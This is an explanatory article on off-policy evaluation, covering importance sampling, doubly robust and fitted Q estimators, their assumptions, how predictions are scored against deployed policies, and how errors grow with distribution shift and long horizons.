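# How Well Off-Policy Evaluation Predicts the Performance of Deployed Policies

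## What off-policy evaluation estimates and how its predictions are scored

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well a new policy for making decisions would perform, using only data collected under an older policy. Companies use it to compare recommendation and advertising systems, roboticists use it to compare controllers, and medical researchers use it to estimate how past patients would have fared under a different treatment rule.

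Off-policy evaluation takes most of its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to earn rewards. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action, possibly at random, based on the available information. On a news site, that information (the *context*) might be a visitor's location and reading history. The action is the article shown in the top slot, and the *reward* is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. The *value* of a policy is the average reward it would earn if deployed, which in this example is its click rate.

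A running system logs the context, action and reward for each decision. The *logging policy* is the policy that made the logged decisions, and the *target policy* is the new one to be evaluated. Each record holds the reward only for the action taken. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives two examples. A website records whether a user clicked on the ad it showed, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one, and a clinic sees the outcome of the treatment a patient received but not of the alternatives. Replaying the target policy over the log is therefore not enough to score it, because the reward is missing wherever the policy would pick a different action.

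The alternative to off-policy evaluation is to run the target policy and measure how it performs. Web companies do this with A/B tests, which randomly assign online users to one of two policies and compare the results. These tests are slow and often fail to show which policy is better. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) reports that 58% of A/B tests at the payments company Adyen were flat or inconclusive, which wasted more than 20 weeks of experimentation time a year. In robotics an untried policy can do expensive damage, and in medicine testing one may be unethical. Estimates from logs are therefore mostly used to screen policies first. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow, in which the estimates are used to remove harmful candidates and A/B tests are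 then used to choose among the few that remain.

### Estimators for single decisions

The simplest setting has one decision per visit, with no effect on later visits. *Importance sampling* (also "inverse propensity scoring") handles it by reweighting the log. The *propensity* of a record is the probability with which the logging policy chose the recorded action. The *importance weight* is the target policy's probability of that same action divided by the propensity. With $\mu$ for the logging policy, $\pi$ for the target policy and $n$ records of context $x_i$, action $a_i$ and reward $r_i$, the estimate is

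$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}.$$

The logging policy picks action $a$ with probability $\mu(a \mid x)$, so multiplying by $\pi/\mu$ makes each action count in proportion to $\pi(a \mid x)$, the probability that the target policy would pick it. Averaged over many possible logs, the estimate equals the true value.

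Suppose a site records 1,000 visits. Its logging policy shows item A 90% of the time and item B 10% of the time. Visitors click on A in 45 of its 900 visits (5%) and on B in 8 of its 100 (8%), so the logging policy averages 0.053 clicks per visit. The target policy would show A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. Each record of A therefore has a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and each record of B has a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8. The 45 clicks on A count as 10, the 8 clicks on B count as 64, and the estimate is 74/1,000 = 0.074 clicks per visit. The estimated *uplift*, the difference in value between the new policy and the one in use, is 0.074 − 0.053 = 0.021.

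Most of that comes from eight clicks. If one more visitor had clicked on B, the estimate would have risen by 0.008 to 0.082. That increase is more than a third of the estimated uplift. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the weighted log is equivalent to only about 155 equally weighted visits.

One repair is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

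The weights average 1 in expectation, but their average in any one log can be higher or lower by chance. They average exactly 1 in the example because B appeared exactly 100 times. If B had instead appeared 110 times and drawn 9 clicks, while A drew 45 clicks from the other 890 visits, the plain estimate would have risen to 0.082 although neither click rate had changed much. The weights would have summed to 1,078, and the self-normalized estimate would have been 0.076. Swaminathan and Joachims show in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* that the self-normalized estimate has some bias in small samples but converges on the right value. It also stays within the range of the rewards, whereas plain importance sampling can return a click rate above 1.

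*Capping* is a cruder fix, in which the analyst picks a maximum $M$ and replaces each weight $w_i$ with the smaller of $w_i$ and $M$. This lowers the variance but adds bias, sometimes a lot. In the 1,000-visit example, a cap of 5 lowers the estimate from 0.074 to 0.050, so the target policy now looks worse than the one already running.

The *direct method* does without weights. It fits a model $\hat q(x,a)$ that predicts the reward of any action in any context, and then averages the predictions for the actions the target policy would choose:

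$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a}\pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a).$$

A model that learned the two click rates correctly would give 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.074 again. A model that did not distinguish between the items would predict 0.053 for everything, and the direct method would estimate no uplift. Real models fail less crudely, but Dudík and colleagues warn that the model is fitted without reference to the target policy, so it may predict poorly for the actions that policy would take, even if it is accurate for actions the policy would never take.

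The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with importance-weighted errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The predictions of the model that ignores the item contribute 0.053 to the estimate. The weighted rewards average 0.074 and the weighted predictions average 0.053, so the correction adds 0.021 and brings the estimate back to 0.074. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the reward model or the propensities are right. But if the target policy always picks a single action per context and the log contains no record in which the logging policy picked the same one, every weight is zero. The estimate then rests entirely on the model, as *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*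 (2026) notes.

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) concludes that the doubly robust estimator "virtually always improves" on importance sampling. Later tests were less favorable, and at Adyen it did clearly worse than importance sampling. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues ran 33 methods across eight simulated environments and found that none was consistently best. Combining a model with weights sometimes did worse than the model alone, for example in complex tasks with long horizons and unknown propensities.

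### Estimators for sequences of decisions

A robot reaching for an object, or a doctor adjusting a drug dose, makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. The number of decisions in an episode is the *horizon*, $H$. In this setting, a policy's value is its average total reward per episode. Researchers often multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ at or slightly below 1. When $\gamma$ is below 1, distant rewards count for less.

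Importance sampling carries over by multiplication. If $\rho_t$ is the importance weight of the decision at step $t$, the whole episode gets the weight $\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_H$. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, also give a step-wise version, which weights each reward only by the decisions up to that point, since later decisions cannot have affected it:

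$$\hat V_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\big(\rho_1^{(i)}\cdots\rho_t^{(i)}\big)\,r_t^{(i)}.$$

Products of importance weights can grow quickly. A weight of 2 at each of ten decisions gives a product of 1,024. It helps to divide by the average weight at each step, which is the sequential form of self-normalization. In tests by Voloshin and colleagues, this step-wise, self-normalized form tended to perform best among the importance-sampling methods. Other methods avoid the product by weighting each record by how often the target policy would reach that situation and take that action, relative to the logging policy. Analysts must estimate this ratio from the log.

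*Fitted Q evaluation* is the sequential counterpart of the direct method, and it needs no propensities. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it in terms of costs, but the arithmetic is the same for rewards. The analyst breaks the log into transitions, each made up of a situation $x$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next situation $x'$, and starts from an arbitrary function $Q_0$. In round $k$, every transition gets a training target

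$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}\big(x', \pi(x')\big),$$

which is the recorded reward plus the previous round's prediction of what the target policy would go on to earn. An ordinary regression of $y$ on $(x,a)$ then produces $Q_k$. After the last round the analyst evaluates the function at the starting situations, with the target policy's first actions, and takes the average. If $Q_0$ is zero everywhere, $Q_1$ predicts one step of reward, $Q_2$ predicts two, and so on until the predictions span the episode. The weak spot is $\pi(x')$. The target policy's next action may be one that the log seldom or never contains in that situation, and a bad guess there goes straight into the next round's targets.

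A doubly robust version exists for sequences too. Jiang and Li work backwards from the end of the episode, treating each step as a single-decision problem whose reward is everything still to come:

$$\hat V_t = \hat V_{\text{model}}(x_t) + \rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(x_t,a_t)\big).$$

Here $\hat Q$ is a fitted prediction of future reward, like the one fitted Q evaluation produces, and $\hat V_{\text{model}}$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over the target policy's actions.

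The remaining approach is to fit a model of the environment that predicts the next situation and the reward from the current situation and action. The analyst then runs the target policy in this model and averages the total reward over many simulated episodes, or *rollouts*. Voloshin and colleagues found that this did well in small environments with plenty of data but was among the worst of the direct methods in high-dimensional ones. Small errors in the predicted situations compound over an episode because each prediction starts from the previous one.

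### What the estimates assume

All of these formulas connect the log to the deployed outcome only under certain assumptions. Four matter throughout.

Computing importance weights requires known propensities. The safest source is a system that randomizes its actions and records the probability of each one as it acts. Otherwise analysts have to estimate the propensities, with some error. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which tests these methods on data from the advertising company Criteo, proposes checks for detecting incorrect propensities in logs. The simplest is to check that the weights average about 1. If they average 1.4 over a large log with moderate weights, something is wrong with the propensities or with the code that recorded them.

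The log must also have *coverage*, meaning that the logging policy had a positive probability of choosing any action the target policy might choose in the same context. If the site never showed B to mobile users, the log contains no data on how B performs on mobile, however long it runs. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that evaluating a given policy requires coverage only along the path that policy would follow, whereas finding the best policy requires coverage of the best policy's path, which nobody knows in advance. Still, Voloshin and colleagues warn that analysts often cannot verify coverage in practice.

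The third assumption is *no confounding*, which means that no unrecorded factor influenced both the logged action and the outcome. This holds automatically when software picks ads from recorded features, but often fails when people make the decisions. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look worse than their charts suggest, the drug will appear to do harm, and the estimate for a policy that withholds it will be too high, even with more data of the same kind.

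Finally, the environment must be *unchanged*. Dudík and colleagues assume that contexts always come from the same distribution and that the same action in the same context always earns the same average reward. These assumptions can fail when news goes stale, competitors respond, or a robot's gripper wears down, so an estimate that is exactly right for last month can be wrong for next month.

Statisticians and economists use different names for some of these assumptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls coverage "positivity" and the absence of confounding at every step "sequential exchangeability". It also lists "consistency", which requires that the recorded reward be the one the same action would have produced under the target policy.

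The analyst must also evaluate the target policy on different records from those used to build it. In an example from Swaminathan and Joachims, the logging policy chooses among 100 actions with equal probability, and the reward is 2 for the right action in each context and 1 for any other, so no policy can have a value above 2. The target policy repeats whatever action the log contains for each context, and no context occurs twice. Every record therefore gets a weight of 100, and importance sampling values this useless policy at 100 or more. Self-normalization brings the estimate back below 2 but does not make the policy any better. Jiang and Li's remedy is to fit on one part of the data and evaluate on another.

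### Scoring a prediction against the deployed outcome

Once somebody has run the target policies, there are several ways to say how good the estimates were, and they can disagree badly. Take five invented policies for the news site:

| Policy | Estimated clicks per 1,000 visits | Clicks per 1,000 visits when deployed |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 70 | 50 |
| P2 | 72 | 55 |
| P3 | 85 | 60 |
| P4 | 80 | 65 |
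| P5 | 90 | 70 |

The *absolute error* is the size of the gap between estimate and outcome, whether the estimate is too high or too low. Here it averages 19.4 clicks, almost as large as the spread between the best and worst policies (20). *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) divides the average error by that spread to make results comparable across tasks; here the result is 0.97. Some studies square the errors before averaging, which lets one very inaccurate estimate dominate the average. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives that as the reason DOPE, a widely used benchmark, scores absolute error instead.

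Correlations measure whether the estimates move with the outcomes, regardless of their level. *Pearson correlation* measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and for this table it is 0.90. *Spearman correlation* is the same calculation on ranks. When there are no ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2/(m(m^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a policy's two ranks and $m$ is the number of policies. Only P3 and P4 are out of order, having swapped places, so Spearman is 0.9. *Kendall correlation* is the number of policy pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, so Kendall is $(9 - 1)/10 = 0.8$. Kendall values are usually lower than Spearman values on the same data, so comparing one study's Kendall with another's Spearman can be misleading.

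*Regret* is the deployed value of the best candidate policy minus the deployed value of the policy with the highest estimate. When a team plans to test the $k$ policies with the highest estimates online, regret@k replaces the single top-estimated policy with the best of those $k$. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) divides the result by the gap in deployed value between the best and worst candidates, so that 0 is a perfect choice and 1 is the worst possible. In the table, P5 ranks first in both columns, so the regret is zero.

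The estimator looks excellent so far on everything except absolute error, but that error can make a worse policy look like an improvement. Suppose the current policy earns 62 clicks per 1,000 visits. All five candidates have estimates above 62, but three of them would actually earn fewer clicks than the current policy. Those three are *false positives*. A *false negative* would be a policy that would beat the current one but whose estimate falls below the current value. *SCOPE-RL* (Kiyohara, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023) expresses both as rates. The false positive rate is the share of inadequate policies that pass on their estimates, here three out of three. The false negative rate is the share of adequate policies that fail on theirs, here none out of two. Computing the uplift does not cancel the overestimate, because the site measures its current policy directly, without that error.

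Egg argues that false negatives do more damage than false positives at Adyen, because a later A/B test will catch a false positive, while a good variant that the filter rejects may never get another chance. This holds when there is a low-stakes test between the estimate and full deployment, but without one, false positives are the greater concern.

Even when an online test follows off-policy evaluation, testing bad policies is harmful. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues construct a case in which two estimators have the same mean squared error (11.3), Spearman correlation (0.413) and regret (zero). The first underrates some good policies, while the second overrates some bad ones and so includes worse policies among the three it would select for an online test. Their proposed measure, modeled on the Sharpe ratio in finance, divides the best selected policy's gain over the logging policy by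 the standard deviation of the values of all the selected policies. The first estimator scores higher on this measure.

All of these scores are themselves estimates, and comparisons with deployed outcomes often involve only a handful of policies. The standard confidence interval for a Pearson correlation uses Fisher's transformation, which takes the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the correlation, adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3) for n policies, and transforms the results back. For a correlation of 0.9 across six policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.99, so the estimator could be nearly perfect or not much use. With 30 policies, it would run from about 0.80 to 0.95. Rank correlations are also uncertain in small samples, and with only four policies a random ordering has a one in 24 chance of being perfect. Fisher's interval also treats the policies as independent draws, so it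 is probably too narrow when several are snapshots of one training run.

The deployed values also contain errors. An A/B test with 10,000 visits for each policy, at click rates around 6%, measures the difference between two policies to within about 6.6 clicks per 1,000 visits at 95% confidence. Neighbouring policies in the table differ by 5 clicks per 1,000 visits, so even exactly correct estimates would sometimes appear to rank two neighbours in the wrong order.

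## How the error grows with distribution shift

An importance-sampling estimate gets less precise as the target policy moves away from the logging policy. A short formula gives the loss of precision for a single decision, and this loss multiplies at every step in a sequence of decisions. Fitted Q evaluation doesn't multiply importance weights, but it can amplify its own regression errors.

### A single decision

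The importance-sampling estimate is an average of $n$ terms $w_i r_i$, so its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{IS}}) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}[w^2 r^2] - V^2\Big),$$

where $V$ is the target policy's true value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the term $\mathbb{E}[w^2r^2]$ is at most the mean squared weight, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. The weights average 1, so their mean square is one plus their variance. In a given context this comes to

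$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = \sum_a \mu(a)\Big(\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\Big)^2 = 1 + \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a)-\mu(a))^2}{\mu(a)}.$$

The sum on the right is the *chi-squared divergence* between the policies. It is zero when they are identical, and the division by $\mu(a)$ makes it large when the target policy favors actions that the logging policy rarely took. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that the sample sizes necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate both depend on this divergence.

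In the 1,000-visit example, the logging policy shows item B 10% of the time and the target policy shows it 80% of the time, so the mean squared weight is 0.2²/0.9 + 0.8²/0.1 = 6.44. With the example's click rates, the estimated uplift of 0.021 has a standard error of about 0.020, so it could easily be due to chance. The site would need about 3,800 visits for an uplift of that size to reach two standard errors.

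*Effective sample size* expresses the same loss as a number of records:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}.$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give the same variance if the rewards were unrelated to the weights. In the example, it is 1,000/6.44, or about 155. This is an approximation because it ignores the rewards, and the estimate's actual variance equals what the site would get by running the target policy on about 135 visits.

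The loss depends on how far the target policy departs from the log:

| Target policy's probability of showing B | Mean squared weight | Effective visits out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (same as the logging policy) | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 900 |
| 50% | 2.78 | 360 |
| 80% | 6.44 | 155 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 100 |

The divergence grows with the square of the change in probability, so small changes reduce the log's effective sample size only slightly. Doubling B's share from 10% to 20%, for example, reduces it by a tenth.

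Effective sample size can be high even when the log lacks actions that the target policy often takes, because analysts compute it only from the logged weights. Suppose the logging policy shows a third item, C, once in 10,000 visits, and the target policy shows C half the time and otherwise behaves like the logging policy. A log of 1,000 visits has about a 90% chance of containing no C at all. Every recorded weight is then about 0.5, and the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, although the log has no data on half of the target policy's choices. Analysts can detect the problem here from the average weight, which is about 0.5 when it should be 1.

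Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, use essentially this case as a counterexample to their own diagnostic, which treats the sample as large enough once the largest weight's share of the total averages below a threshold such as 0.01. They expect the diagnostic to work in many natural problems, but it can fail when the target policy favors a rare action.

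### Why long sequences are harder

An episode's weight is the product of its one-step weights. If both policies choose actions without regard to the state, the episode's mean squared weight is therefore the one-step mean squared weight raised to the power of the number of steps. The table below assumes a logging policy that picks between two actions with equal probability.

| Target policy's split between the actions | One step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
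|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 1.04 | 2.2 | 50 |
| 70/30 | 1.16 | 19 | 2.8 million |
| 90/10 | 1.64 | about 20,000 | 3 × 10²¹ |
| 100/0 | 2 | about 1 million | 10³⁰ |

The last row can be checked by counting. A policy that always takes the same action matches a fair-coin logging policy for 20 steps in a row in about one episode in a million (2²⁰). A log of a million episodes would therefore contain about one usable episode, with a weight of about a million. A 60/40 policy is much closer to the logging policy, so a thousand 20-step episodes would give an effective sample size of about 460. That would fall to about 20 if the episodes were 100 steps long.

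Real policies choose actions based on the current state, so the one-step factor varies from period to period. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulates a family-support program that decides in each period whether to make an extra home visit. The logging policy visits with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on how well the family is functioning, while the target policy visits with probability 0.9 in the two neediest states and 0.1 in the others. The one-step mean squared weight ranges from 1.06 for the best-functioning families to 1.64 for the second-neediest. Even if it were 1.06 in every period, the mean squared weight over 64 periods, the longest horizon in the simulation, would be about 48.

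The mean squared weight can exaggerate the amount of data required, because extremely rare and extremely large weights may dominate it without affecting most logs. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a better guide for long sequences. They measure the difference between policies by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the weight when the target policy generates the data:

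$$D = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log w].$$

"The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling" proves that importance sampling needs roughly $e^{D}$ samples, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target policy's data distribution from the logging policy's. The estimate is probably close with many times more samples than that, but with many times fewer it can fail even when every reward is 1 and the correct estimate is therefore 1. The threshold is sharp only on a logarithmic scale, and only if the logarithm of the importance weight stays near its average under the target policy.

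For the 60/40 policy, $D$ is about 0.02 per step, so the required sample size is about 7 after 100 steps and about 560 million after 1,000. Using the mean squared weight instead gives 50 and 10¹⁷. Even the smaller requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps. Rare rewards, such as purchases, raise it further because the error in estimating a small rate has to be small relative to that rate. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate bound for rare events, and *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) tightens it into a single necessary and sufficient condition.

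Analysts also cannot rely on the logged data to reveal this error. Chatterjee and Diaconis tested the usual check, estimating the variance from the sample itself, in a case equivalent to evaluating a 70/30 target policy from a 50/50 log over 100 steps. They set every reward to 1, so they knew the actual error. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even when the sample was too small for an accurate estimate. The episodes with enormous weights had not yet appeared, and the weights in the sample were all close to zero.

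Errors in estimated propensities compound as well. If each propensity is 2% too low, the weight of a 32-step episode is about 90% too high. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) tested importance weighting for sharing data between the two groups of an A/B test, with horizons from 1 to 32 steps and 500 repetitions of each setting. Plain weighting beat a simple comparison of group averages at one step but became unstable as the horizon grew. A variance-minimizing version did well at moderate horizons but deteriorated sharply at longer ones because the propensity errors compounded.

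### Weighting situations instead of whole episodes

Much of this variance comes from tracking the exact route by which an episode reached a state. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the variance can fall when the route is ignored. In its example, states are arranged in a circle, and one action moves clockwise while the other moves counterclockwise. If the logging policy moves clockwise 60% of the time and the target policy moves counterclockwise 60% of the time, the mean squared weight of a 100-step episode is about 5 million. But the two policies spend the same share of time in each state, so each record needs only the weight for its own action, and the mean squared weight of a record is 1.17 at any horizon.

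In general, the method gives each record the weight

$$\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_\mu(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)},$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ and $d_\mu(s)$ are the shares of time that the target and logging policies spend in state $s$. The analyst knows the policies but not these shares, because they depend on how the environment responds. Liu and colleagues estimate the ratio from a balance condition. In the long run, the weighted flow into a state has to match the weight on that state. Their procedure looks for a set of weights for which no function in a chosen class can detect an imbalance.

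The method works only if the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next, the log includes every state the target policy would visit, and the functions used for the weights and for detecting imbalances are flexible enough. When Voloshin and colleagues tested it on environments represented as images, they found it hard to choose a suitable class of functions, and the method sometimes did worse than other direct methods.

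Weighting states does not always reduce the variance, even when the ratio is known perfectly. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives a two-step problem in which the variance was 0.23 with whole-episode weighting, 0.27 with step-wise weighting and 0.32 with state weighting. Errors at different steps can cancel under whole-episode weighting, and changing the weights can prevent this. The usual ranking tends to return over long horizons. The paper proves that the variance of whole-episode weighting grows exponentially with the horizon under mild assumptions, while that of the other two can grow only quadratically under further conditions.

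### How fitted Q evaluation amplifies errors

Fitted Q evaluation learns from individual transitions, so it can work even if no logged episode follows the target policy from start to finish, but its regressions must be accurate in the situations the target policy would reach. Theorists measure the mismatch between the log and the target policy with a *concentrability coefficient*, $C$, the largest ratio between how often the target policy would produce a situation–action pair and how often that pair appears in the log. If the target policy would spend 30% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the log, $C$ is at least 30. When $C$ is 30, a regression's mean squared error can be up to 30 times higher on the target policy's data than on the log.

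Suppose the regression in each round has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the log. When these errors add up without being amplified between rounds, the error in the final value is at most about

$$H\sqrt{C\varepsilon}.$$

With 20 steps and a typical regression error of 0.01 (so $\varepsilon = 0.0001$), the limit is 0.2 if the log matches the target policy perfectly and 1.1 if $C$ is 30. The increase is serious but not exponential. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that if $C$ is infinite, no method can reliably improve on a policy without further assumptions, however much data it has.

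The bound assumes *policy completeness*, a demanding condition that requires the regression to be able to fit the training targets in every round, including targets built from earlier, inaccurate predictions. Being able to represent the correct final answer is not enough.

Suppose, for example, that a model with one feature predicts future reward as $\theta x$. Every logged situation has $x = 1$ and leads to one with $x = 1.2$, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If $\theta$ is too high by 0.01 in one round, the next round's training targets are too high by 0.99 × 1.2 × 0.01, or about 0.012, and fitting them makes $\theta$ too high by the same amount. After 100 rounds the error has grown by a factor of about 30 million. More transitions of the same kind would not help, although records of what happens after $x = 1.2$ might.

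*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that no estimator can avoid this kind of problem in general, even when the value of every policy is exactly linear in $d$ known features and the log covers those features as evenly as possible. Under these conditions, ordinary regression works well for a single decision, but for $H$ decisions the paper constructs an environment in which any method needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records.

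In an example with 20 features and 10 steps, the log contains ten ordinary states at each step but omits a special state that the target policy passes through. The features are set up so that the special state is worth √10 times as much as an ordinary one, so a linear prediction for it multiplies any error by about 3.2. Over ten steps, the error grows by a factor of 100,000. The only informative rewards in the log come at the last step, and each is +1 or −1. The target policy is worth 0 if these rewards average exactly 0 and 1 if they average 0.00001, and telling the two cases apart takes on the order of 10 billion rewards.

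The log in this example lacks the state that matters, and $C$ is infinite. But the log does cover every direction in feature space, which normally lets a regression generalize to cases outside the data. The proof shows that this kind of coverage is not enough for sequences. Wang, Foster and Kakade also show that policy completeness is sufficient to avoid the problem, and so is a small enough shift between the log and the states that follow under the target policy. In the second case, their bound on the squared error contains a product of one shift factor per step. A factor of 1.1 at every step comes to 6.7 over 20 steps and almost 14,000 over 100.

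Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, shows that for some problems without a fixed end, the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of features. This holds even if the analyst chooses the best possible data-collection plan in advance and learns the exact reward and transition probabilities at every logged point. With 21 features and $\gamma$ at 0.99, the bound exceeds 10 trillion logged steps.

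This happens because each record relates one prediction to another. Suppose again that the value is $\theta x$, and that a situation with $x = 0.9$ earns nothing and leads to one with $x = 1$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the record implies that $0.9\,\theta = 0 + 0.9\,\theta$, which is true for every $\theta$, so the record is accurate but can't be used to determine $\theta$. In Zanette's constructions, the informative records lie in a tiny region whose location nobody knows beforehand. In one of the constructions, where the goal is to find the best policy, someone who could keep experimenting would find that region quickly. Problems with a fixed number of steps do not have this particular difficulty, because an analyst with exact records could work backwards from the end.

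### What happened in experiments

These proofs concern worst cases, and real features might produce smaller errors. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, tested this on six standard simulated control tasks under unusually favorable conditions. They trained a target policy for each task and took their features from the last hidden layer of the network that had learned to predict its value. The log always contained 1 million samples from the target policy. They then added up to 2 million samples from random behavior, or 1 million from one of four weaker policies, and fitted the values by linear regression. They chose the regression's tuning parameter by checking which setting gave estimates closest to the true values, which nobody could do in a real application.

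Adding data generally made the estimates worse, and the error sometimes grew exponentially with the number of rounds. The researchers also used the logs to test whether the estimate was accurate enough to distinguish the target policy from the weaker policy in the same log. In 19 of 24 comparisons, the typical error was larger than the real difference between the two policies. In nine of them, the error exceeded 1,000, while the real differences ranged from 4 to 146.

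Error also grew, though less sharply, with least-squares temporal difference learning, which solves for the final values directly instead of by repeated regression. On a simulated walking task where values averaged about 337, the method's typical error rose from 14 with the target policy's data alone to 68 with 2 million random samples added.

Missing coverage cannot explain these failures, because at least 30% of each log came from the target policy. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues point out that importance sampling with correct weights would therefore have done well. The results show that regression can fail to estimate the policy's value accurately even when the features are good enough to represent it. They apply most directly to linear regression on fixed features, and they do not show that a neural network trained end to end would fail in the same way.

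Voloshin and colleagues built the Caltech OPE Benchmarking Suite (COBS) to compare 33 methods, and they varied the horizon and the policy mismatch separately. They put the two on a common scale by raising the largest one-step importance weight to the power of the horizon. By that measure, a maximum weight of 2 over 16 steps is equivalent to a maximum weight of 16 over 4 steps. Starting from a short horizon and similar policies, they found that lengthening the horizon made the error about 10 times worse, while a comparable increase in mismatch made it about 100 times worse. A short horizon therefore does little to limit the error if the policies are very different. The scale uses only the most extreme weight, however, so the two changes may not have been equally severe in other respects.

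Fitted Q evaluation and state weighting lost less accuracy than importance sampling as the mismatch grew, and fitted Q evaluation was the best direct method when data were scarce. But in the hardest environment, a racing game with 1,000 steps and rare rewards, none of the direct methods clearly beat averaging the logged rewards, which amounts to assuming that the target policy performs the same as the old one.

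A comparison from October 2026 complicates the advice to use fitted Q evaluation on small logs. Yu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested six standard estimators and a new one on 6,700 combinations of a log and a target policy. All the environments had a finite list of states, so the researchers could calculate the true values exactly. The new estimator is a neural network trained beforehand on many synthetic evaluation problems with known answers. These are the average absolute errors for four of the methods:

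| Estimator | Grid navigation (4–32 episodes) | Tumor treatment (8–48) | Vehicle dispatch (4–24) | Simulated sepsis care (24–160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-wise, self-normalized importance sampling | 1.52 | 1.23 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.98 | 2.33 | 13.25 | 0.47 |
| Fitted model of the environment | 0.95 | 1.69 | 1.37 | 0.21 |
| Pretrained network, one per domain | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

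Fitted Q evaluation beat importance sampling only in grid navigation, and in vehicle dispatch its error was more than 20 times larger. A likely reason is that Yu and colleagues used tables of values, which cannot generalize to situation–action pairs missing from a small log. Neural networks can generalize to those pairs, which may make the estimates more or less accurate.

The pretrained network had the lowest error in all four domains, even at the greatest policy mismatch tested. Part of its accuracy came from pretraining. Retraining it without the logged data raised its error in grid navigation only from 0.79 to 0.81, but more than tripled its error in vehicle dispatch. The network also depends on its practice problems resembling the real one, and in a real application nobody would know how closely they do. When the rewards in those problems were randomized, its error in grid navigation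 reached 1.68, higher than that of any standard estimator.

*Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation* (2026) tested policies that choose among multi-step routines in a grid with five possible moves. It recommends step-wise importance sampling when the horizon is short and the log records which routine was running. Its own variant of fitted Q evaluation does not need that record and remained competitive.

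### Missing actions, selection and change

All the calculations for importance sampling so far assume coverage. Where it is missing, a larger log does not help. Suppose half of a site's visitors use mobile phones, the logging policy shows B only on desktop computers, and the target policy would show B to everyone. Desktop visitors click on B 8% of the time. Plain importance sampling gives every mobile record a weight of zero and converges to 0.04 clicks per visit. Self-normalization converges to 0.08, which is right only if mobile visitors would click on B as often as desktop visitors do. The direct method uses its model's predictions for mobile visitors. Without an assumption about those visitors, we can conclude from the log only that the true value is between 0.04 and 0.54.

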